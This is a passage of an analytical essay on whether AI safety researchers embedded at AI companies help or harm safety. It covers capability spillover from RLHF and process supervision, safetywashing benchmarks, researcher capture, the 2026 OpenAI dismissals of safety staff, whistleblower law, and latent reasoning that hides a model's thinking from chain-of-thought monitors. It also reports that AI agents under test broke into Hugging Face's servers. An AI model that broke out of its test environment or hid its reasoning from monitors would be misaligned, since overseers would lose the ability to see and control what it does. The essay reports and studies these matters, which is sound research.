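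This is a good argument for starting early, but starting early helped less than Christiano had hoped. He conceded that most of the follow-up research did not work well on models of GPT-3's size. More advanced methods, such as having models debate each other, needed models roughly a hundred times larger than he had expected before they became interesting, so safety researchers could perhaps have waited and lost little.

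He also doubted that slowing down would have helped much. If developers had avoided RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then invested more abruptly. He may be right, but his argument depends on the later rush making up for most of the delay, and a few more years before it might have given governments time to prepare.

A few days is a believable estimate of one researcher's counterfactual effect, but it looks low for the whole technique, because people clearly preferred InstructGPT and few companies were ready to copy it. The rest of the dispute depends on how quickly funding leads to progress, which neither side measured.

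### The engineering around the technique

Christiano thought there was a better argument for harm than the one about RLHF, which was that safety-motivated people had helped OpenAI train language models in general. By his account, when Geoffrey Irving's team began training language models on human preferences in 2018, it had to build a lot of infrastructure for working with large models. Engineers can use that infrastructure for any purpose.

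Embedded researchers will find this kind of spillover hard to avoid, because they earn influence over decisions by doing useful work. They can limit it by choosing which work to help with. Writing tests for monitorability speeds the team up less than making its training runs faster, though a good test still helps engineers find bugs.

How much a safety researcher speeds up a paradigm also depends on who would otherwise do the work. Large companies can usually hire another engineer to speed up a training run, so the counterfactual effect of a safety researcher doing it may be small. A small team with a promising new method and no money may have no other candidate, so a capable safety researcher could bring the paradigm forward by months.

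### Grading reasoning step by step

OpenAI produced a smaller case of the same kind in 2023. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues) compared two ways of judging a model's solutions to mathematics problems: checking only the final answer, and checking every step, which is called process supervision. The researchers collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They trained a separate model on each kind of feedback and used it to pick the best of many attempted solutions. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78 per cent of problems, against 72 per cent for the one trained on final answers.

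The researchers argued that process supervision is safer because it rewards a model for reasoning in a way people endorse, while rewarding final answers can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to succeed. Process supervision also improved the results, so they said it had a negative alignment tax and hoped this would encourage other developers to adopt it.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) were more critical of this line of work in *Safetywashing*. "Scalable oversight" means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, but they complained that researchers increasingly used the term for process feedback and better mathematics scores, with no specific safety problem in mind.

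The lasting speed-up from step-by-step grading was probably modest. DeepMind researchers had already compared grading steps with grading final answers in 2022, so the idea was not OpenAI's alone. When reasoning models arrived, OpenAI chose not to grade their chains of thought, and DeepSeek reported that grading steps had not been worth the extra computing when it trained R1. The safety benefit also shrank, because companies dropped the technique.

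### When interpretability suggests a new architecture

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model produces its answers, and these explanations can help people design a different model. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. If "Ms Okafor" appears in a text and "Ms" appears again later, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor".

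*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used a task named after the induction head to help improve state-space models. These models carry a running summary of the text, so they handle long passages with less computation than transformers do. Existing versions were poor at recalling earlier words and comparing words across a text. The researchers tested them on small artificial tasks, including the induction head task, and designed a new layer, H3, that could do both. A small language model using H3 came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity, where lower is better. A hybrid that kept two of the transformer's attention layers scored one point lower than the transformer.

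A related group then used a wider set of such tasks to design Hyena, published in 2023. It matched a transformer's quality with 20 per cent less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens.

This happened without embedding anyone, because Anthropic published its finding and academics elsewhere used it. An embedded interpretability researcher would tell the host company first, which would give it a lead but may keep the idea from its rivals for a while. It is also uncertain how much Anthropic's work sped up the field, because neither H3 nor Hyena displaced the transformer. Researchers had also used tests of recall for years before anyone described induction heads, so the designers might have found the same weakness a little later without Anthropic's work.

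### What safety benchmarks measure

These cases are few, so evidence about safety research as a whole would help. Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They gave 27 base models and 26 chat models twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each model's capability score was the weighted combination of its test scores on which the models differed most. For chat models, this combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation in test scores.

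They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed order. They also compared the safety scores with the computing power used in training for the 21 chat models for which they could estimate it. A higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark (chat models) | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
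|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in oversight research | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 | −0.09 |
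| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability and computing power. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better score on TruthfulQA and describe this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

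These figures don't show that safety work causes capability gains. Ren and colleagues attribute the high correlations mostly to the reverse effect, in which more capable models know more and so answer more of the safety questions correctly. They compared finished models from different developers and did not vary how much safety work went into each. A technique could make a given model more truthful without making it more capable, even though the two scores rise together when developers build bigger models.

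A safety technique can also have spillover when the correlation is low. More capable models in the study were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, so Ren and colleagues would count better resistance as genuine safety progress. But a bank may refuse to buy a chatbot until it resists jailbreaks, so a technique that fixes the problem could bring in a lot of money without changing any capability score.

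To measure spillover directly, researchers would have to apply a safety technique to one of two otherwise identical models and compare how useful the models become. InstructGPT came close to this and reported a large gain in usefulness. But this kind of experiment measures only the gross effect, because researchers still wouldn't know when another team would have found the same technique.

### The argument that safety research at AI companies does net harm

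Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that a technical safety researcher does expected harm by working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The argument has four premises:

1. Safety methods can't catch up. Other engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, faster than anyone can invent general ways to contain them.
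2. Safety work feeds capabilities. Tools for inspecting and aligning models help companies sell them, and research on dangerous abilities gives other people ideas for building them.
3. Competition changes the job. A company under pressure can tell a safety researcher to do work they never agreed to, and dismiss them if they refuse.
4. A visible safety team helps the company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

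If safety methods can't catch up, the conclusion follows, because even a small speed-up would have no benefit to offset it. But this premise has the least support in the post. The history of readable reasoning at OpenAI provides some support, since monitorability declined despite years of work, but this is far from showing that no general method can succeed.

RLHF is good evidence that safety work can contribute to capabilities, but it doesn't show how much. Mergers and investment deals at all three companies make the claim about competition plausible. Ellen also reports hearing second-hand that Google managers had moved some safety researchers' hours to Gemini models, but says this could not be confirmed.

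80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and lists jobs at these companies, disagreed with Ellen. It thinks such jobs, including some outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers. In its published advice, it argues that the line between safety and capabilities is fuzzy, and that much of the work that makes models more useful probably doesn't make them more dangerous. Ellen asked what that last claim was based on, which is a fair question because a harmless improvement can still bring in money that pays for dangerous ones.

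According to the advice, moving faster could also keep less careful projects out of the field. Ellen replied that staff at each of three competing companies could reason the same way about the other two.

One commenter argued that if a safety-minded person turns the job down, a less skilled and less concerned person will take it, and the company will advertise its safety work just the same. Ellen's replies addressed another of the commenter's points, that worried employees could become whistleblowers. Ellen knew of no researcher who had done so. Someone else asked why it would be worse for a member of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI, to take such a job than for an outsider. Ellen answered that it can be limiting to treat this only as an individual's decision. If career advisers and the wider safety community stopped recommending the companies, many people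 would notice, and Ellen would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs".

The commenter's argument about replacement works better for engineering than for reputation. Another programmer can write nearly the same training code, so one person's refusal barely slows the company down. But the company can't easily replace the reassurance a respected safety researcher provides, because it depends on that person's reputation. A well-known researcher should therefore worry more about how the company uses their name, and an unknown one more about the code they write.

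The same commenter thought that people in an organisation gradually come to share beliefs, so persuasive safety researchers could make a whole company more careful. Ellen instead expects that long hours among well-paid colleagues will make it harder for the researchers to keep their judgement about safety.

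## How placement can bend a researcher's judgement or silence it

Ellen worries about capture, in which a researcher comes to see things the way the host team does. A researcher can also lose independence while their judgement stays sound. They may still think a design is dangerous but be unable to stop it, publish the evidence or discuss it with outsiders without risking their job.

Outsiders hear far more about lost independence than about capture, because a researcher whom the company overrules may resign, write an open letter or talk to a journalist, while a captured researcher sees nothing to complain about. The number of public disputes at a company is therefore a poor guide to how common capture is there.

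### How a team's view becomes the researcher's

Capture can begin with hiring, because people who think nobody should build a certain kind of AI rarely apply to join the team building it, and the team has little reason to hire those who do. After joining, a researcher who spends a month repairing the team's evaluation code will want the launch to go well and will learn which objections the engineers consider naive. Some of those objections are naive, which makes it harder to notice when the team dismisses a good one.

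Companies often pay partly in equity, so the researcher also has a financial stake in the result. Suppose someone holds shares worth $2 million and expects a three-month delay to cut the company's value by 2 per cent. If their advice decides the matter, recommending the delay costs them $40,000. Few people would consciously trade safety for that sum, but it gives them a motive to check the case for delay more strictly than the case for going ahead. Equity can also make a researcher more careful, because an accident would lower the share price, but it gives them no financial reason to prevent harm that falls entirely on other people.

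Departures can change a team's outlook even if nobody changes their mind. Let $w$ be the share of a team that is worried about the system it is building. Each year 30 per cent of the worried people leave, but only 10 per cent of the others do, and half of the replacements are worried. Next year's share is

$$w' = 0.7w + 0.5\,\bigl(0.3w + 0.1(1-w)\bigr) = 0.8w + 0.05.$$

When worried researchers leave a team faster than their colleagues, their share of the team can shrink. In an example with invented rates, that share falls from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent after five years and settles at 25 per cent. If only 30 per cent of the replacements are worried, it settles at 12.5 per cent. The pattern is realistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI himself, told Fortune (2024) he suspected that other safety staff had resigned because they also thought the company was close to building general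 AI and not ready for it.

By year five, many of the people who saw the code and disagreed with the design have left. A researcher who joins then will find that nearly everyone there who has seen the code thinks the design is fine, and can mistake this for a well-informed consensus.

A researcher may change their mind inside a company for good reasons, since they will learn things that outsiders don't know, and some of those things will be reassuring. One way to distinguish this from capture is for the researcher to write down, before joining, which results would be a reason to oppose the design, and to leave the list with someone outside. If those results later appear and the researcher has since decided that none of them count, the outsider should ask why.

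### Sponsored research in medicine

Nobody seems to have measured capture among embedded AI researchers. A similar problem has been studied more in medicine, where manufacturers pay for much of the research on their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsorship. It was written for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. A risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in sponsored studies.

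| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 in 100 sponsored studies did. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to show a difference in either direction.

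Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of the usual quality checks, such as how researchers allocated patients to treatments. The sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The bias must therefore come from something those checks don't cover. A company can test its drug against a weak competitor, or choose a question that is likely to produce a favourable answer. The lower agreement between results and conclusions in the sponsored studies suggests that some bias also enters when people write up what they found.

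Reviews that examine only method can miss bias in embedded researchers' work, because the people who choose the tasks influence the result more than those who check the statistics. A safety researcher could run a flawless test of how well a looped model can be monitored, using tasks where nobody expected a problem, and an outside reader would find nothing wrong with the paper.

The medical figures can't show how often this happens in AI, or why. A sponsor may have persuaded its scientists (capture) or withheld the studies it disliked (lost independence). It may also have funded only products that already looked promising, which would produce some of the difference without any misconduct. The planners of a drug trial usually choose what to measure, such as survival, in advance. Safety researchers often have to decide as they go, so their preferences can probably affect the result more.

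### What company laboratories study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked directly at the choice of research questions. The study collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178, about one in eight, that dealt with safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

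The companies' research increasingly concentrated on pre-release work, especially alignment and testing, while their attention to problems that appear in use, such as biased answers, declined. Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, false answers and copyright. On several of these subjects, an unwelcome finding could help somebody sue the company or argue against a feature that earns it money.

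That fits capture, but it also fits other explanations. Companies have unfinished models, which universities mostly lack, so it makes sense for companies to study alignment and testing. Companies also decide which of their research to publish. If staff studied addictive features and the company kept the results, the gap would be evidence that staff had lost independence, but their judgement might be fine. Fortune (2024) reported that when the policy researcher Miles Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that it had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research.

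Someone who joins a team working on a new paradigm would mostly do the pre-release work that companies already favour. The neglected subjects matter to that researcher mainly because the team may not welcome questions about them. For example, it may gladly accept a test of whether the model hides its reasoning, but lose interest when the same researcher asks whether its new training method makes the model harder to stop using.

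### Staff who kept their own view

Working at an AI company does not reliably bend people's judgement. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking for AI development to slow down. Jasmine Wang, then a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, later put the number at 1,386, including herself. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, she guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees of the leading companies, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

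Many of the signatories presumably hold equity that could lose value in a slowdown, so the letter is evidence against the strongest claims about capture, but it is weaker evidence about the people embedded most closely. It asked the US government to pace the whole industry, which is easier to support than asking one's own team to stop while its competitors carry on. An engineer can sincerely want a general slowdown and still judge their own project too generously. The views of the 90 per cent who did not sign are also unclear, because some may never have seen the letter and others may have agreed but been afraid to sign.

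Some researchers were blunt about their employer while they worked there. Mikita Balesni wrote publicly that he was at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that the company allowed him to say so. After a year or less at the company, neither had lost his independence.

### Being right without being able to act

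A team can let a researcher speak freely and still deny them the means to act on what they say. When OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, it promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be provided over four years. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never come close to getting that share. His sources, about half a dozen people who knew how the team worked, said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

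Both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month. Leike then wrote publicly that the company should put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). The company disbanded the team and said it was redistributing the work.

The promise was weak even as written. It covered a fixed amount of computing, while OpenAI kept buying more. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be 2.5 per cent of the 2026 total. The promise also set no yearly schedule, so outsiders could not tell when OpenAI had broken it. A safety researcher negotiating a placement would do better to ask for a modest share of each quarter's computing, with the figure reported to the board.

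Executives can also set aside employees' warnings to meet a release schedule. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who relied on The New York Times. If the account is accurate, the two employees had noticed the right problem early enough and told the right people.

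### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang on 1 October 2026. All three had jobs that involved people outside the company. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and he worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, the subject of the 2025 paper he had led with Korbak. The three later wrote in a joint letter that Wang had coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown.

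The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid designs that do much more reasoning without writing it down. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

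Meanwhile OpenAI and METR were negotiating over the Hugging Face investigation. Mia Glaese, who led research and safety at OpenAI, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak talked with him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

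On 1 September *The Information* published its story about recurrent depth in Astra. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

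They describe different explanations:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details of what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies it.
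- Wang says the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. By her account she had once needed that access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. They also deny being the source for *The Information*, as does Greenblatt.

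On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They asked the company to keep its public commitment to embed outside safety auditors, to ensure that its most advanced models can still be monitored, and to continue supporting open dialogue between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by Mowshowitz). According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had coordinated their own outside contacts with board members and top executives.

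OpenAI replied the next day in a statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company endorsed the letter's points about auditors and monitorability, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also said the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

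A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. In Wang's case, she said the company did not object to the access to the mailbox itself, but she did not say what it did object to.

### What remains unknown

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or who received it. Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). The Journal wrote about the internal designs of models. The two outlets may be loosely describing the same information or referring to different secrets. It is also unclear how many other employees used disappearing messages, and what happened to the others whom security staff questioned.

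Much of the public argument rests on all three having been prominent advocates for safety. This is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because investigators who suspect a leak to a well-known safety researcher will start with the people who talk to him, and most of those will be colleagues who share his concerns. A sincere investigation would therefore have produced much the same list of names as a pretextual one.

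OpenAI's denial isn't strong evidence either, because it would have issued one whether or not it was true. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the company would have expressed support for the letter whether or not it meant it. Protecting people's privacy could explain why OpenAI is reluctant to publish details, but not why the three, by their own account, got no written explanation themselves.

Both sides may also be telling the truth as they see it. Balesni removed what he considered secret before he shared the proposal, but someone else at OpenAI might think that the remaining text, combined with what Greenblatt already knew, revealed how a model worked. This is hard to settle because the messages were deleted, so neither side can show what they contained. Balesni has said that part of him hopes it was "just a badly executed investigation", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three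 safety researchers over Signal chats*.

Other employees can become more cautious without knowing who is right. They know that three people whose work brought them into contact with outside safety researchers lost their jobs, but not which act the company objected to, so the safest response is to talk to outsiders less. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations. Neither side has published a survey of the staff.

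The case also shows that researchers placed early are most likely to need outside advice on the subject that is most dangerous for them to discuss. They join early to influence the architecture, which is among the secrets that companies guard most closely. Anthropic keeps its architecture secret even from METR.

### What happened in November

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissing them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin reports that they set a deadline of 13 November for answers to 11 sets of questions. OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly, and a letter from individual members does not legally oblige a company to reply.

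On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, so the fear that it would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR has not come true so far. The terms still limit what employees can contribute. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research, another of the four, may not publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. An employee who is willing to talk can therefore point Apollo towards evidence, but Apollo can't publish what they say on their word alone. Wang had already worried in October that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was going on.

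California sued OpenAI on the same day over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. Its introduction does not mention the dismissals, but it quotes current and former employees on the danger of losing control of AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI answered that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has yet tested the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to demand internal documents about how OpenAI treated staff who raised concerns.

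### Rules and rights inside the company

Written rules on outside contact are the easiest remedy, and both sides of the October dispute should want them. The rules should name the organisations that staff may talk to, the approved channels and the person who can authorise an exception. They should also cover disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice and OpenAI treated as grounds for suspicion. If Balesni's authorisation had specified in writing what he could send to Greenblatt, there would be much less to dispute now.

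A rule that nobody may discuss architecture with anyone outside the company would be clear enough to protect researchers from accidental violations, but it would also prevent them from getting a second opinion on the most important choice. A better arrangement would let them consult one or two outside experts who have signed the same confidentiality agreement as the staff.

Publication rights help against lost independence, and a little against capture, because a researcher who knows that critics will read the result has a reason to be careful. Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. An employee could ask for the same term before joining, along with a review deadline so that the host can't delay publication until the finding no longer matters. The medical evidence suggests that the researcher should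 also write down the questions and tests before seeing any results, since a right to publish is of limited use if the host has already steered the work towards harmless questions.

A company can pay a safety researcher in cash instead of equity, or an outside body can pay the salary. Either removes the direct gain from a successful launch, but not the wish to please colleagues or the fear of dismissal. A company can also use equity to control staff. OpenAI once asked staff to sign non-disparagement agreements tied to their shares, so a critic stood to lose a great deal of money. It released former employees from these agreements after protests in 2024. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, gave the company credit for this but said that people might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’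 of AI*.

A second reporting line lets a researcher go around a manager who wants to launch. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that by June 2024 OpenAI had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members. But access to the board does not protect the person who uses it. In an interview summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says HR officially warned him for sending the board a memo on security. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, an explanation much like the ones Korbak and Balesni gave two years later.

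Balesni also had a board member who would listen to him, and he still lost his job. The reporting line would protect researchers better if the committee had to review the evidence before the company could dismiss anyone on a safety team. A real leaker might receive about a week's more salary than under the present system, but an innocent researcher would get a hearing from people who do not report to the executives the researcher had criticised.

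Employees have some bargaining power even without formal rights. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies respond to staff who object loudly because they fear losing people they need. Objecting works best when many staff do it together, because a company can replace three safety researchers more easily than a tenth of its workforce.

### What whistleblower law covers

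The law would probably not have protected the three researchers' communication with outsiders. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, explained soon after the dismissals that California protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but not those who disclose information to private third parties or the press. He added that the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, and that a dismissal can be wrong even if it is legal. Nolan agrees that the three likely would not qualify for protection. They might still have a claim if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for what they had said internally.

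SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, adds protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. The report must concern a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

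These protections cover emergencies better than design disputes. Agents escaping from a test environment could well count as a specific danger. A proposal to run eight loops instead of four probably would not, even if it made every later model harder to monitor, because nobody can say which disaster it would lead to. A researcher placed early will mostly have concerns about design. The law's future is also uncertain. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill, which he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating, that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. The bill would undo much of SB 53, though it is unclear whether it would also remove the whistleblower protections.

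*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, proposed that staff be able to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Legislators could adopt a narrow version of the last part by protecting disclosures to an auditor the company has hired. Employees would have no right to brief a journalist or a rival, so secrecy would still serve most of its purposes. If the company dismissed the employee who was the auditor's main contact, it would have to show a court what they had done wrong.

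## What researchers outside the leading companies can shape

A safety researcher outside the AI companies can publish without their permission and can't be fired by them for talking to the wrong person. But to influence a new paradigm, an outsider has to know it is coming, have a system to experiment on, and reach the people who choose the design. Employees get these things more easily, though not automatically. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, some employees say they have little more access to models than academics do.

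### Computing power and secrecy

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010. The gap in computing power is now wide. Geiping and colleagues trained their looped model on up to 4,096 graphics chips at a US national laboratory. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 100,000 for Astra, at least 24 times as many. Transformer gives the same figure for a frontier model in 2025 and puts the computing bill at hundreds of millions of dollars.

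Secrecy is probably the bigger obstacle to early influence, because outside researchers can often test an idea on a small model, but they can't find out that way which ideas a company is using. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish around 2022. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read drafts for unflattering implications. Researchers then avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved for publication, so some work that outsiders might have seen was never done.

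Even after Astra's release, outsiders disagreed about whether it used recurrent depth. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026), published within a week of the launch, still referred to architecture "rumors", while TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* presented recurrent depth as a feature of the product. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which covers events up to October 2026, notes that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed it, so outside researchers who wanted to test Astra's design couldn't be sure what it was.

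### Studying latent reasoning while it was public

The general idea was already public 21 months before Astra. In December 2024, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut. The team worked at Meta and the University of California, San Diego.

An ordinary language model finishes each pass with a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and uses it to choose the token from which the next pass starts. Coconut skips the token and passes the hidden state on directly:

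$$\text{written reasoning: next input} = e(x_{t+1}), \qquad \text{latent reasoning: next input} = h_t$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the token the model has just written, $e$ turns it into numbers, and $h_t$ is the hidden state. The hidden state can carry much more information than one token, but nobody can read it as text. Hao and colleagues first trained the model on written solutions, then replaced one more written step with latent ones at each stage until no written steps remained. Recurrent depth also hides reasoning, but by looping layers before the model picks a token.

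Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, which was already five years old. On a logic test they designed, GPT-2 with Coconut answered 97 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 77.5 per cent for the same model with written reasoning. On school mathematics, Coconut did worse, with 34.1 per cent compared with 42.9 per cent. Meta released the code, and GPT-2 was small enough for other researchers to train their own copies easily.

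Two months later, Geiping and colleagues released the weights of their much larger looped model, Huginn, along with intermediate versions, code and training data. Training took 21 sessions of up to 12 hours each, or at most ten and a half days of computing. Two earlier attempts had failed. In one, the model produced the same hidden state for every token. In the other, it learned to ignore the previous round's result, so 32 rounds were no better than one. The team published both failures and how it fixed them, which helped safety researchers understand the design but could equally have saved a company some expensive mistakes.

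They also trained a matching model without loops on the same data. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 9 to 10 per cent of school mathematics problems, while the model without loops solved about 2 per cent. Readers in February 2025 had reason to think that companies might try the idea. By July 2025 there was enough research in the field for a review paper, *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025).

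Outsiders did follow up, mostly to find out how these models worked, and some of their findings were reassuring. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined Huginn as it did arithmetic and found limited evidence of readable steps inside the loops. Extra rounds brought only marginal gains and left the model far behind models that write their reasoning down. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing Coconut's hidden steps hardly affected it, while disturbing written steps had a large effect, which suggests that the hidden steps often did very little.

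*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about logic puzzles. The models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed every hidden reasoning step, so Coconut's advantage on these tests seemed to come from its training.

The hidden steps did matter on school mathematics problems, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often read them. One problem asks how long someone spends on three crosswords at ten minutes each and eight sudoku puzzles at five minutes each. When the researchers converted Coconut's hidden states into the most closely matching words, they found 30, then 40, then 70, which are the steps a person would write. They recovered full solutions for 65 to 93 per cent of the questions that the models answered correctly, depending on the model. They had less success when the model was wrong, which is when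 understanding its steps matters most for monitoring.

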